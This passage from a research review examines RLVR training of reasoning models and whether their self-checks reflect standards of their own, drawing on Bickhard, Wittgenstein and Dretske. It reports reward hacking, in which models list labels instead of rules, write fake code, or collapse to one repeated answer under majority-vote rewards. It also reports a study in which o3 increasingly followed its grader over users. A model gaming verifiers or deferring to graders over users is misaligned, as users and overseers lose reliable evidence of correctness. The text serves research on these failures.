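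They then show that, in an idealised form of training with no sampling noise, the share of hacks among accepted answers, q = H / (G + H), grows exactly when the sum of two terms, "hack bias" and "leakage", is positive. The hack bias is never negative. Other things being equal, it increases with q, so hacks that are already common get more reinforcement. Leakage is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, the share of hacks shrinks.

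Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Correctness affects training only through the verifier's verdicts, so the questions, responses, verdicts and network parameters would follow the same distribution whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers, which supplies new information about correctness. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

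In the counting example, the verifier's verdicts contain no sign that 12,499 is wrong. If the trained model still rejects that answer, the basis for rejecting it must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining text or smaller problems that the verifier graded correctly. Such a model could not simply be reproducing its verifier's decisions.

Such a model would need to check the right condition, and an experiment by Helff and colleagues (2026) shows how that condition can narrow. In their inductive reasoning task, a model sees labelled examples and has to state a general rule. If 2, 4 and 10 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 7 are labelled "no", a suitable rule is "even numbers". But the verifier tested only whether the response gave each example its correct label, so a response could pass by listing "2 yes, 3 no, 4 yes" and so on, without stating a rule.

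Models trained with RLVR often listed labels instead of finding rules. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. In a training run, the verifier's score kept rising after about step 250, while success at finding rules stalled. With a stricter verifier, the two measures did not diverge.

A model that compared its list with the examples would correctly find that every label matched, but this would test only part of what the question required. The Countdown model's check was similarly incomplete, because comparing the result with the target could not alone detect a number used twice.

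### Rewards with little or no information

Rewards that do not track correctness at all have produced surprising results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and compared the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
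| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For Qwen, random rewards gave almost three quarters of the improvement that correct ones did. With Llama and OLMo models, uninformative rewards usually had little effect or lowered accuracy. Most of Qwen's benefit disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, and gains from rewards other than those for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

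A random reward cannot favour right answers, because every response has an expected advantage of zero. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a probability. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping restricts only decreases, below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 is limited in both directions, at 0.04 and 0.06. Random updates therefore tend to make already likely tokens more likely.

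The effect of training with uninformative rewards on accuracy depends on what the base model was already likely to write. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, along with the output it predicted, although it had no means of running code. Answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for answers without it. After training, over 90 percent of its answers contained code. When Shao and colleagues instead made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

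Code does not fully explain the gains, since accuracy on MATH-500 rose just as much when the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python. Other researchers dispute the role of clipping. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, where the model has already seen the test questions in training. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text for 54.6 percent of problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers through which training on incorrect rewards might bring out memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds the bias from clipping too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider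 the question open.

Whichever account is right, a higher score after RLVR doesn't by itself show that the reward taught the model anything about correctness. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and many experiments on self-verification also used one. Comparisons between two differently trained copies of the same model are safer, because both copies start with the same behavior.

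### Agreement and confidence as rewards

If an uninformative reward can bring out what a model already does well, a reward based on the model's own answers might work better. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and used its most common answer as the label. Attempts that matched the label earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The model trained directly on the test questions but never saw the correct answers.

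Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The score of a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces rose from 51.7 to 69.2 percent, so the method could also help a model that already reasoned at length. The results for other models conflict. Zuo and colleagues report gains for most of the Llama and Mistral models they tried, while Shao and colleagues tested the same method and often found no gains outside the Qwen family.

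Only 37 percent of Qwen's labels on the AIME were correct at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the label even when the label was wrong, so they correctly earned no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why training works despite bad labels.

Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose that 20 attempts contain one right answer, three copies of the same wrong answer and 16 other wrong answers, all different. The most common answer becomes the label, so the three copies are rewarded. The 16 other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so 80 percent of the rewards are correct. But each copy of the repeated wrong answer has an advantage of +2.38, while the right answer has −0.42, so training on this question makes the mistake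 more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular wrong answer wins more votes in each round, and uses outside tools to interrupt it.

The gain on the AIME may therefore come mainly from the questions where the vote was right. The initial vote was right on 37 percent of all the AIME questions, so a model that always gave its most common answer would score about 37 percent without learning any new solutions. But giving the most common answer more consistently cannot explain the results on AMC, another set of competition problems, where a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial votes. Either improvements on some questions carried over to others, or training changed something more general, such as how reliably the model finished its answers.

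*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) removes even the comparison between attempts. Its method, Intuitor, gives a trace a higher reward when the model is more confident as it writes. It measures this confidence, called "self-certainty", by how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Intuitor matched GRPO with correct labels on mathematics and was competitive on programming.

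Rewarding agreement between attempts or confidence does not require the model to check any step of its reasoning. If the model finds and repairs an error, it earns more reward only if the repair brings the trace closer to the other attempts or makes the model more confident in the text that follows. These rewards help because agreement and confidence initially correlate with correctness, but nothing in the training preserves that correlation.

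### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also used majority votes, but trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer and on much larger sets of questions. On two of three sets, the model matched the peak accuracy of a copy trained with correct labels. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

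A model trained with a majority-vote reward can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer on every attempt, because every attempt then agrees with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which a model still derived the right result but no longer used it as its final answer. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, had trained for 846 steps on science questions with rewards based on majority votes. On one question, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. On another, about a turning wheel, it derived the right expression and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, so all of them earned the full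 reward. These are two selected traces from a small model, so they don't show how common the problem was.

Later work suggests that long training on such rewards normally ends in collapse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement with rewards based on confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. They argue that these rewards "sharpen" the model by strengthening its initial preferences, which helps where confidence already matches correctness and harms where it doesn't. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's starting abilities than on the details of the method. Gupta and Joshi put the limit on training before collapse at roughly 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings. In one of the runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent in some 260 steps while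 the reward itself kept rising.

A model can lose the ability to solve many problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which training on majority votes kept average accuracy the same or raised it, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7 percent.

Collapse is less likely on small training sets. Shafayat and colleagues saw none when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, probably because the model soon settled on an answer to each question and the updates stopped. On larger sets, they kept training stable by taking all the labels from the original model, so that the model in training could not change its own targets. Stopping early also worked, but they needed some correct labels to know when to stop.

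A little outside information helps a lot. In studies from 2026 that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems well, but not when they chose at random. Another method accepted a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean confirmed it, and did about as well as training on correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that such help is needed because consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still found no formal account of when majority labels are reliable.

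He and colleagues also used self-verification as the reward on problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Accuracy kept improving without the usual collapse. They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the rest of the pattern, because this kind of check tests the answer against the problem and a model cannot pass it just by repeating itself. In the planning experiments with GPT-4, however, the model judged its solutions badly even when a simple program could check them.

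### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

A model that produces errors that the verifier accepts is not necessarily pursuing reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not automatically make it pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before high scores. If a model earned its reward by adding numbers correctly, it gets better at adding numbers. It would come to pursue reward itself only if thinking about reward had helped to produce the rewarded behaviour. Turner did not rule this out, but argued that people should not assume it.

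In the arithmetic experiments, the model trained with the "python" fault learned to write fake programs, which it could do without representing the verifier. Random rewards encouraged code that a model could also write without representing the verifier.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives evidence of something closer to a goal. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader.

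A fixed habit from earlier training cannot easily explain this, because the researchers had only just taught the models what the grader favoured, and a model has to use that information to follow the preference. The result is compatible with Turner, since reasoning models can write about how someone will score their work, and training can reinforce such reasoning when it leads to high scores. In this run, more training went with more deference to the grader. The models may have acquired a general habit of meeting any stated marking scheme, which is weaker than seeking reward for its own sake. Because the researchers planted the models' beliefs, the experiment doesn't show how often o3 reasons about a grader in ordinary use.

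The worry about self-verification is that a model's check could drift from testing whether an answer satisfies the equation to predicting whether it will pass. Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences the models followed, but did not examine their checks. In the experiments with faulty verifiers, Egashira and colleagues recorded their models' answers, but did not ask the "python" model whether −33.05 was the right sum. It might have accepted the figure, or it might have redone the subtraction and rejected it, much as Qwen2.5-3B could still calculate 68.4 grams while answering 0. A faulty reward clearly changes a model's answers, but it is still unknown whether it also changes what the model would count as a mistake.

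## Can a model's mistake count as an error for the model itself?

An observer can often see that a system has made a mistake, but it is harder to say when the mistake is also an error for the system. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, argued that for a mistake to count as an error for the system, the system itself must be able to detect it. He developed this condition as part of a theory of how animals or machines can represent anything at all.

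### Errors that only an observer can see

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches the heating on or off. If someone puts a lamp next to it, the strip might warm to 21 degrees and switch the heating off while the rest of the room stays at 16. Anyone in the room can say that the thermostat has the temperature wrong. But its strip and switch are in the same state as they would be if the whole room were at 21 degrees, so the mistake cannot affect what the thermostat does next.

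In *Levels of Representationality*, Bickhard uses the term "functional presuppositions" for the conditions a device relies on. For example, a thermostat presupposes that heat won't leave the room faster than the heating can replace it. That is a fact about how the device fits its surroundings, and Bickhard writes that such presuppositions are "not written on the wires".

Bickhard makes a similar point about states inside a system. A researcher may find that certain activity in a frog's brain occurs whenever a certain pattern of light reaches its eye, and conclude that the activity represents the light. The researcher can observe both, but the frog has only the activity, which carries no information about what it corresponds to. He calls the researcher's error "observer semantics" and applies the same criticism to neural networks. Training can link a pattern of activations to a category of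 inputs, but the network does not learn from this that the link exists or what the activations are linked to.

On Bickhard's view, a probe that successfully predicts correctness from a model's hidden states shows what an observer can learn from the model. It would be evidence that a mistake counts as an error for the model itself only if the model's later steps depended on the same signal.

Some philosophers tried to explain error without requiring the system to detect it. Jerry Fodor considered an internal state that cows normally cause but a horse sometimes causes on a dark night. He proposed that the horse case is the mistake because it depends on the cow case. Horses would not cause the state if cows didn't, but cows would still cause it if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison molecule that fits a cell's receptor by mimicking one of the body's own signals. The poison's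 effect depends on the signal's effect in the same one-sided way, but the cell isn't misrepresenting anything. Even if Fodor's test worked, only someone who could see both the animals and the internal state could apply it.

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) gives a practical reason for his stronger condition. A system that cannot detect its errors, "however fallibly and occasionally", cannot use them to guide its behaviour or learn from them. *Interaction and Representation* gives a logical reason as well, which is that something can be right for a system only if it could also have been wrong for that system.

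### How an anticipation fails

An old sceptical argument seems to show that a system cannot detect its own errors. To find out whether a representation is accurate, the system would have to compare it with the world, but it knows the world only through its representations, so any check would be circular.

Bickhard avoids the circle by having the system anticipate its own future states. In his example, a frog's visual system reaches a state that usually occurs when a fly is nearby. That state indicates that the frog can flick its tongue and that doing so will lead to the internal state that comes with eating. If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble someone has tossed in front of it, the eating state does not follow. The frog need not compare pebbles with flies, because the failure is a difference between the internal state it anticipated and the one it reached, and this difference can change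 what it does next.

The frog's goal does not have to represent anything either. It can be a switch that ends the activity when some condition holds and otherwise sends the system back to try again. The thermostat has such a switch, so it can detect that the strip is still too cold, but it cannot detect that the lamp has caused a false reading. Bickhard welcomes such trivial cases, since evolution could hardly have started with a complicated one. He writes in *Levels of Representationality* that what matters is whether information about the failure is available to the system, whatever the system does with it.

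Bickhard's theory allows for two kinds of failure. An activity may reach none of the end states the system anticipated, which shows that the anticipation was false. Or it may reach one of them without satisfying the goal, which he calls an instrumental error. A failure doesn't reveal its cause, and Bickhard says only that at least one of the presuppositions must have been false.

Detectable error is the first of five conditions in *The interactivist model*. The system must also have access to what it anticipates and be able to compare that with what happens. Fourth, the content must belong to the state itself. Three dots in Morse code fail this test because they stand for S only to someone who already knows the letter. Finally, the arrangement must be able to arise from parts that represent nothing.

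These conditions rest on Bickhard's claim that an activity succeeds when it helps keep the system in existence, as swimming towards sugar does for a bacterium, and fails when it does not. He told Singularity Weblog, in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, that robots as currently conceived do not maintain themselves in this way. A system might therefore detect its errors without meeting his full requirements.

### A missed target in a trace

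Suppose a model has to make 51 from 5, 7 and 8. It writes 8 × 5 + 7 = 47, notes that this is not 51, then tries 7 × 8 − 5 = 51 and stops.

Much of this resembles Bickhard's account. The model has a condition to meet, stops when the result meets it and otherwise tries again. In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied, the result and the target are both in the input, so the model can compare them without an answer key. This comparison controlled whether the model stopped, since switching off a few attention heads left it searching even after it had found a solution. An attempt can fail because proposing an expression does not make it equal the target.

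The trace also weakens Bickhard's objection to neural networks. He was writing in 1993 about networks that passively sort inputs into categories. A reasoning model's output becomes part of its input, so what it does at one step affects what it encounters at the next.

But the model probably did not expect 51 when it wrote 8 × 5 + 7. Someone trying the keys on a ring one by one is not mistaken every time a key fails to turn. The 47 is at most an instrumental error, because the calculation produced a number, as expected, but not the one the puzzle required.

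An arithmetic slip is a mistake in a fuller sense, but a model searching for a target number can miss it. The Countdown model miscalculated 87 − 38 − 3 and so rejected a valid solution. It could detect that its result didn't match the target, but not that its subtraction was wrong, so it treated the expression as the problem. Nothing in the trace made the slip an error for the model, although it was one for the researchers.

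Rechecking comes closer to a disappointed anticipation. Suppose the model writes 8 × 5 + 7 = 57, relies on that result for several lines, then recalculates and gets 47. The new result conflicts with one the model was already using. If the model then changes the lines that depended on 57, the conflict has guided its behaviour, as Bickhard requires.

Even then, the model differs from the frog in an important way, because it produces the result that it checks. A pebble does not become food when the frog mistakes it for a fly. In the trace, the model compares a target it was given with a number it calculated itself. If it had wrongly written 8 × 5 + 7 = 51, the comparison would have succeeded and the model would have stopped. If it could send the expression to a calculator, it would be much more like the frog.

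Bickhard has a partial answer, because he faced a similar problem in explaining how a system could represent numbers. An animal can't encounter the number three in its environment. He imagines one system that tries an action three times before giving up, and a second that interacts with the first and can register that the first has done something three times. The first system's activity is then part of the second system's world.

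When a model rereads its trace, the lines it has already written stay the same, and whether a sum in them is right does not depend on how confident the model was. But the same network writes and rereads each line, so if it handles a certain kind of sum wrongly, it may do so both times.

The trace also differs from Bickhard's fuller cases, in which failure sets off learning. When a reasoning model finds a mistake in ordinary use, the rest of the trace changes but the network doesn't. The only failures that changed the network were those the external verifier detected during training. According to *Interaction and Representation*, a system that cannot detect its errors does not really learn, and any apparent learning is "pre-formed or pre-designed". One could reply that RLVR plainly makes models better at solving problems. One could also count the verifier and the training program as part of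 the learning system. Bickhard's condition would then hold for the whole system, but the network that people later use is only one part of it.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

Using the same network to produce and check a solution raises a problem that Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He was writing about a private language, whose words refer to "what can be known only to the speaker" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Private Language*). In section 258, someone tries to give a sign its meaning by concentrating on a sensation while writing the sign down. When they use the sign again later, they have only their own impression to judge whether the sensation is the same. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that it then makes no sense to talk about being right.

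*Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reconstructs the reasoning as follows. A sign has a meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect, and the private speaker has no way to draw that distinction. The paper adds that, strictly speaking, the passage supports a different premise from the one in this reconstruction. One can object, for instance, that a use might be wrong even if the speaker could never find out.

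Arithmetic is not private in this sense, because 8 × 5 + 7 is 47 whatever a model writes, and so the model can get it wrong. But a worry from section 258 still applies to the model's check of its own answer. If the check always agrees with the first answer, then for the model there is no difference between a result that is right and one that seems right.

Section 265 is closer to the case of a model checking its work. Wittgenstein imagines a person who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to confirm the time by picturing a page of the timetable. If nothing can test the mental picture, it cannot confirm the memory. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares the person to someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that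 a report is true.

A model that rereads its mistake 17 × 24 = 398 and writes "yes, that's correct" may not have checked the multiplication. Even if it repeats the multiplication, it may copy the earlier result when that line is still in view. Asking the model to solve the problem several times from the beginning is a better check, because random slips will usually differ between attempts. But if the model misunderstands the question in the same way each time, the attempts will agree on the wrong answer.

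### Another route to the answer

A model can check its own answer without repeating the reasoning that produced it. Suppose a model solves x² − 5x − 24 = 0 by factoring and gets 8 and 3. Substituting 3 into the equation gives 9 − 15 − 24 = −30, so 3 is wrong, and the model can go back and find −3. The model made its mistake when reading a sign from the factors, and the substitution avoids that step because it needs only a few multiplications and subtractions.

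A check is also more independent if it returns to the question than if it starts from the model's own working. If the model had miscopied the equation as x² − 5x − 14 = 0, it would have found 7 and −2. Substituting them into the miscopied equation would confirm the mistake, but substituting 7 into the original gives −10 rather than 0. A check against the original can still be incomplete. If the model had given 8 as the only solution, 8 would have passed the check even though −3 was missing.

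People check their mental arithmetic with the same faculty that produced it, and no one considers those checks worthless. Someone who adds 58, 67 and 49 from the top gets 125 and then 174, while adding from the bottom gives 116 and then 174. A slip in carrying a digit is unlikely to produce the same wrong total both ways. But a person who has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 will repeat that mistake in any calculation that uses it, whatever order they work in.

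A check's value depends on whether it tends to fail in the same places as the solution. The check doesn't have to come from a separate mind or machine, and a separate source doesn't guarantee that it will fail in different places. When NVIDIA's system gave credit to its own flawed Olympiad proofs, three outside models did too.

### Measuring independence

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, fixes every error its check flags, and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the check misses 20 percent of the wrong answers, 6 remain and accuracy rises from 70 to 94 percent. If the check tends to miss the same errors the solver makes, and so misses 70 percent of them, 21 remain and accuracy rises to 79 percent.

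Repeating the check makes the difference larger. Suppose each miss in the first case happens by chance, while in the second case the check misses the same 21 answers every time.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers left, chance misses | Wrong answers left, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 21 |

The right-hand column is like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A real check would fall somewhere between the two columns, and a second look would catch only some of its misses.

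A test on planted errors could hide the problem. The check in the right-hand column might still catch 80 percent of the mistakes that researchers insert into problems the model can solve. The test would then show a miss rate of 20 percent, although the check misses 70 percent of the model's own errors.

Comparing those two rates would not isolate the shared blind spots either, because the questions that a model gets wrong are also harder to check. In a fairer test, the model would check its own answers to the 30 questions it got wrong, along with equally plausible wrong answers to the same questions from another model. If it missed 70 percent of its own errors and 40 percent of the other model's, the difficulty of the questions would explain about 12 of its 21 undetected errors, and the overlap between the solver and the check would explain the other 9. To rule out a bias toward its own text,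 researchers would have to present both sets of answers in the same way, for example as a user's work.

Existing results do not quite provide this comparison. Tsui tested models on their own errors and on another model's, but the two sets came from problems of different difficulty. RISE benefited from having models practise on their own latest solutions, which suggests that training can affect the overlap. Training with an answer key can expose the errors that a model's check would have missed, so the check may learn to catch mistakes that the solver still makes.

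A useful check has to be sensitive to errors as well as independent of whatever caused them. A check that flags answers by tossing a coin is independent of the solver, but on average it would miss 15 of the 30 wrong answers and flag 35 of the 70 right ones.

### What detection leaves open

Some of a reasoning model's mistakes are errors for the model itself by Bickhard's test for detection. The clearest cases are those in which the model checks an earlier step by a different method, gets a conflicting result, and revises its reasoning because of the conflict. The detection can be unreliable and still count, because Bickhard says only that a system can "fallibly" discover that its anticipations were false (*The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*). The same trace can also contain mistakes that are errors only for an observer, such as a misreading of the question that affects the solution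 and every check of it.

Even simple systems can detect their own errors, however. Some computer memory stores extra bits calculated from the data. If a stray particle flips one bit, the stored extra bits no longer match newly calculated ones, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the bit to flip back. The memory makes this repair without help, using a check that the same fault is unlikely to defeat. Yet engineers decided that the data should stay as written, and few people would say that the flipped bit violated a standard of the memory's own.

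Detection also doesn't distinguish a model that tests its answer against the question from one that predicts what the verifier would accept. Both would register 47 as a failure and try again, but the first would have failed to solve the puzzle, while the second would have failed to produce an answer that would pass. Bickhard's condition establishes that a mismatch can count as an error for the model, but not which standard the model has fallen short of or what makes that standard the model's own.

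## Does training make the standard of correctness the model's own?

A norm, in the broad sense used here, is any non-arbitrary standard by which something can go well or badly. A heart is subject to a norm because it can pump badly, unlike a glacier, which has no incorrect way to slide down its valley. An intrinsic norm belongs to the system itself, unlike a standard that only an observer or designer applies to it.

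Computer memory that repairs its own flipped bits follows a standard that engineers built in. A reasoning model's standard also came from outside, because a program scored its answers during training. Philosophers disagree about what could make such a standard the system's own. Some say this depends on how the system learned the standard, others on whether the system needs it to keep existing, and others on whether the system can question it. Most of these ideas are older than reasoning models, so applying them to learned checking takes some inference.

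### A function that comes from learning

Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state gains a function when learning puts it to use because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a particular state when it sees red pellets. If the bird pecks at them and likes the taste, learning connects that state to pecking, partly because the state and the pellets occur together. The state then has the function of indicating red pellets. If a red bead triggers it, the bird has made a mistake by a standard that came from its own learning.

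Dretske's conditions exclude the computer memory, because engineers designed its response to flipped bits and it learned nothing. They also exclude thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin considers one answer, that learning gives a system some independence from what its designers knew, but accepts that a full defence would need more.

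The Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied seems to meet the conditions. Its hidden states encode whether the result matches the target, and this information helps determine the verdict. Submitting a matching result earned the reward during training, so the reward favored strengthening the link between the match and the verdict. When the researchers steered the model into accepting 52 for a target of 46, the state that should have indicated whether the result matched did so incorrectly.

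But that job could be to indicate either that the result matches the target or that the verifier will accept it. The comparison with the bird favours the match. Taste explains why the bird learned, but on Dretske's account the state indicates pellets, not a pleasant taste. By the same reasoning, the verifier's approval explains why the model learned, but the state indicates a match. Neither Dretske nor Butlin discusses this case, and the analogy does not settle it, because the match and the approval almost always occurred together in training. The match is also the more plausible candidate because the prompt contains the target but not the verifier, so the model can predict approval only from whether the result matches. The argument is weaker for problems that do not state a target, where researchers have not traced what the model's signal of correctness responds to.

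Training can reinforce a check without giving it a function. Butlin builds on a theory of biological function in which a feature's function is the effect that caused it to persist. Hearts persist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function and the thumping sound is a side effect. RLVR can likewise reinforce checks that made no difference to whether the answer was correct. A kind of check would have the function of catching errors if it raised the success rate, but not if it merely accompanied correct answers.

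### From functions to goals

Dretske's conditions may be too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by comparing its label for each photograph with the correct one. Through this training, a pattern of internal activity that correlates with pandas came to produce the label "panda", so AlexNet meets the conditions. Butlin objects that AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, but does not pursue a goal.

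Butlin therefore adds the condition that the system must learn to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet could not learn this, since its label for one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, an output can change the situation the system faces next, and the reward may come only after many more steps.

A base model fails this condition too. During training, the next word it sees comes from the text, regardless of what the model predicted. According to Butlin, a language model can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences.

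RLVR seems to provide both. Writing 17 × 20 = 340 brings no reward by itself, but it can lead to one because later tokens can use the 340. GRPO gives every token the same credit, but that need not disqualify it, because Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a method that averages the total reward that followed each action and does not represent how the action led to that reward.

The conclusion depends on whether one output is a single token or the whole answer. If it is a single token, each output changes the next input, as Butlin requires. If it is the whole answer, RLVR looks more like a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents, because their choices don't affect the situation they face next. A model's answer to one training question likewise doesn't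 affect which question follows.

The token-by-token description fits best when the final answer depends on the trace. Yu and colleagues found that on many simple tasks the answer hardly depends on it. On those tasks, training cannot have reinforced a check for its effect on the answer. The same training could therefore produce goal-directed checking on hard problems and checks that hardly affect the answer on easy ones.

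By this account, the verifier's absence in ordinary use makes no difference. Developers often stop training a system and then run it unchanged. Butlin argues that such a system is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, also calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems, and asks whether such an agent can deserve praise or blame.

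The answer is different for a model that learned to check by imitation. Butlin denies that a system is an agent if it was trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does. Butlin's reason is that the value of each action explains why the original agent performed it, but not why the copy does. The copy learned to match its examples and would have learned a pointless action just as readily. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned to copy R1's traces, are close to this case.

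### When someone else chose the reward

One objection is that the model had no part in deciding what counted as success. DeepSeek wrote the program that rewarded R1-Zero, whereas the bird eats the pellets because it likes them. On this view, the model has learned to meet DeepSeek's standard and has none of its own.

Dretske himself argued in a 1993 paper that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* had discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

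One reply is that where a standard came from and what it does now are separate questions. The bird did not choose its tastes either, and people take many of their standards from others. A pupil who learned multiplication from a teacher's ticks and crosses can later use it to find a mistake in the teacher's own work, so the teacher no longer decides what meets the pupil's standard.

A reasoning model's standard also affects what the model does now. When the Countdown model's result doesn't match the target, the model tries again, even though no program has rejected the result. But this effect alone can't make the standard the model's own, because the memory's check also affects what the memory does now. So the reply also needs Dretske's requirement that the system acquired the check by learning.

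The pupil also uses the standard to criticize the teacher who taught it, and the Countdown experiments did not test whether a model can do the same to its verifier. If the model only predicts what the verifier would accept, its checks could still have the same effect on ordinary problems as checks for correctness. Learning can explain why a check has a function without showing that the function is to find the truth.

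### What a failed check costs the model

A bacterium that swims towards sugar makes its own membrane and machinery from what it takes in, and it falls apart if it takes in too little. According to enactivism, an approach that explains minds through the activity of living bodies, norms come from this need for self-maintenance. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it sustains the process that keeps the bacterium alive, and poison is bad because it disrupts that process.

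*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) lists three requirements for an agent. It must set itself apart from its surroundings, be a source of activity, and regulate that activity by norms. The paper rejects identities and norms supplied by an observer. For example, a desk, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because someone uses them together, and people often call a robot an agent partly because it performs well by a measure its designer finds useful.

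Di Paolo (2005) argued in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that a system has the right kind of norm only if it regulates itself in relation to the conditions it needs to survive, as well as producing itself. Things can then go better or worse for the system before it breaks down.

Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that these requirements don't mention being alive, so they don't exclude software by definition. Language models still fail to meet them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model depends on people to keep it running, does not set its own goals, and was shaped by a loss function "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". Birhane and McGann (2024) write in *Large Models of What?* that "nothing is risked by ChatGPT when it is prompted and generates text". In their view, all the values in such an exchange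 belong to the user and to the people and companies behind the model.

If a deployed model's check misses an arithmetic error, the user may lose money, but the network stays the same, as it would if the check had caught the error.

*From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different theory, that of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defined a system by the way its own operations produce and maintain it. The paper classes a running neural network as "allopoietic", meaning that something else builds it and it cannot reproduce its own components.

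Some of the evidence in these arguments is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models never "realize" a mistake unless someone prompts them, and treat this as a sign that the models lack norms of their own. Reasoning models do find and correct some of their own mistakes without being prompted, so this evidence no longer holds. The main argument doesn't depend on it, because it concerns what a failure does to the system rather than whether the system detects the failure.

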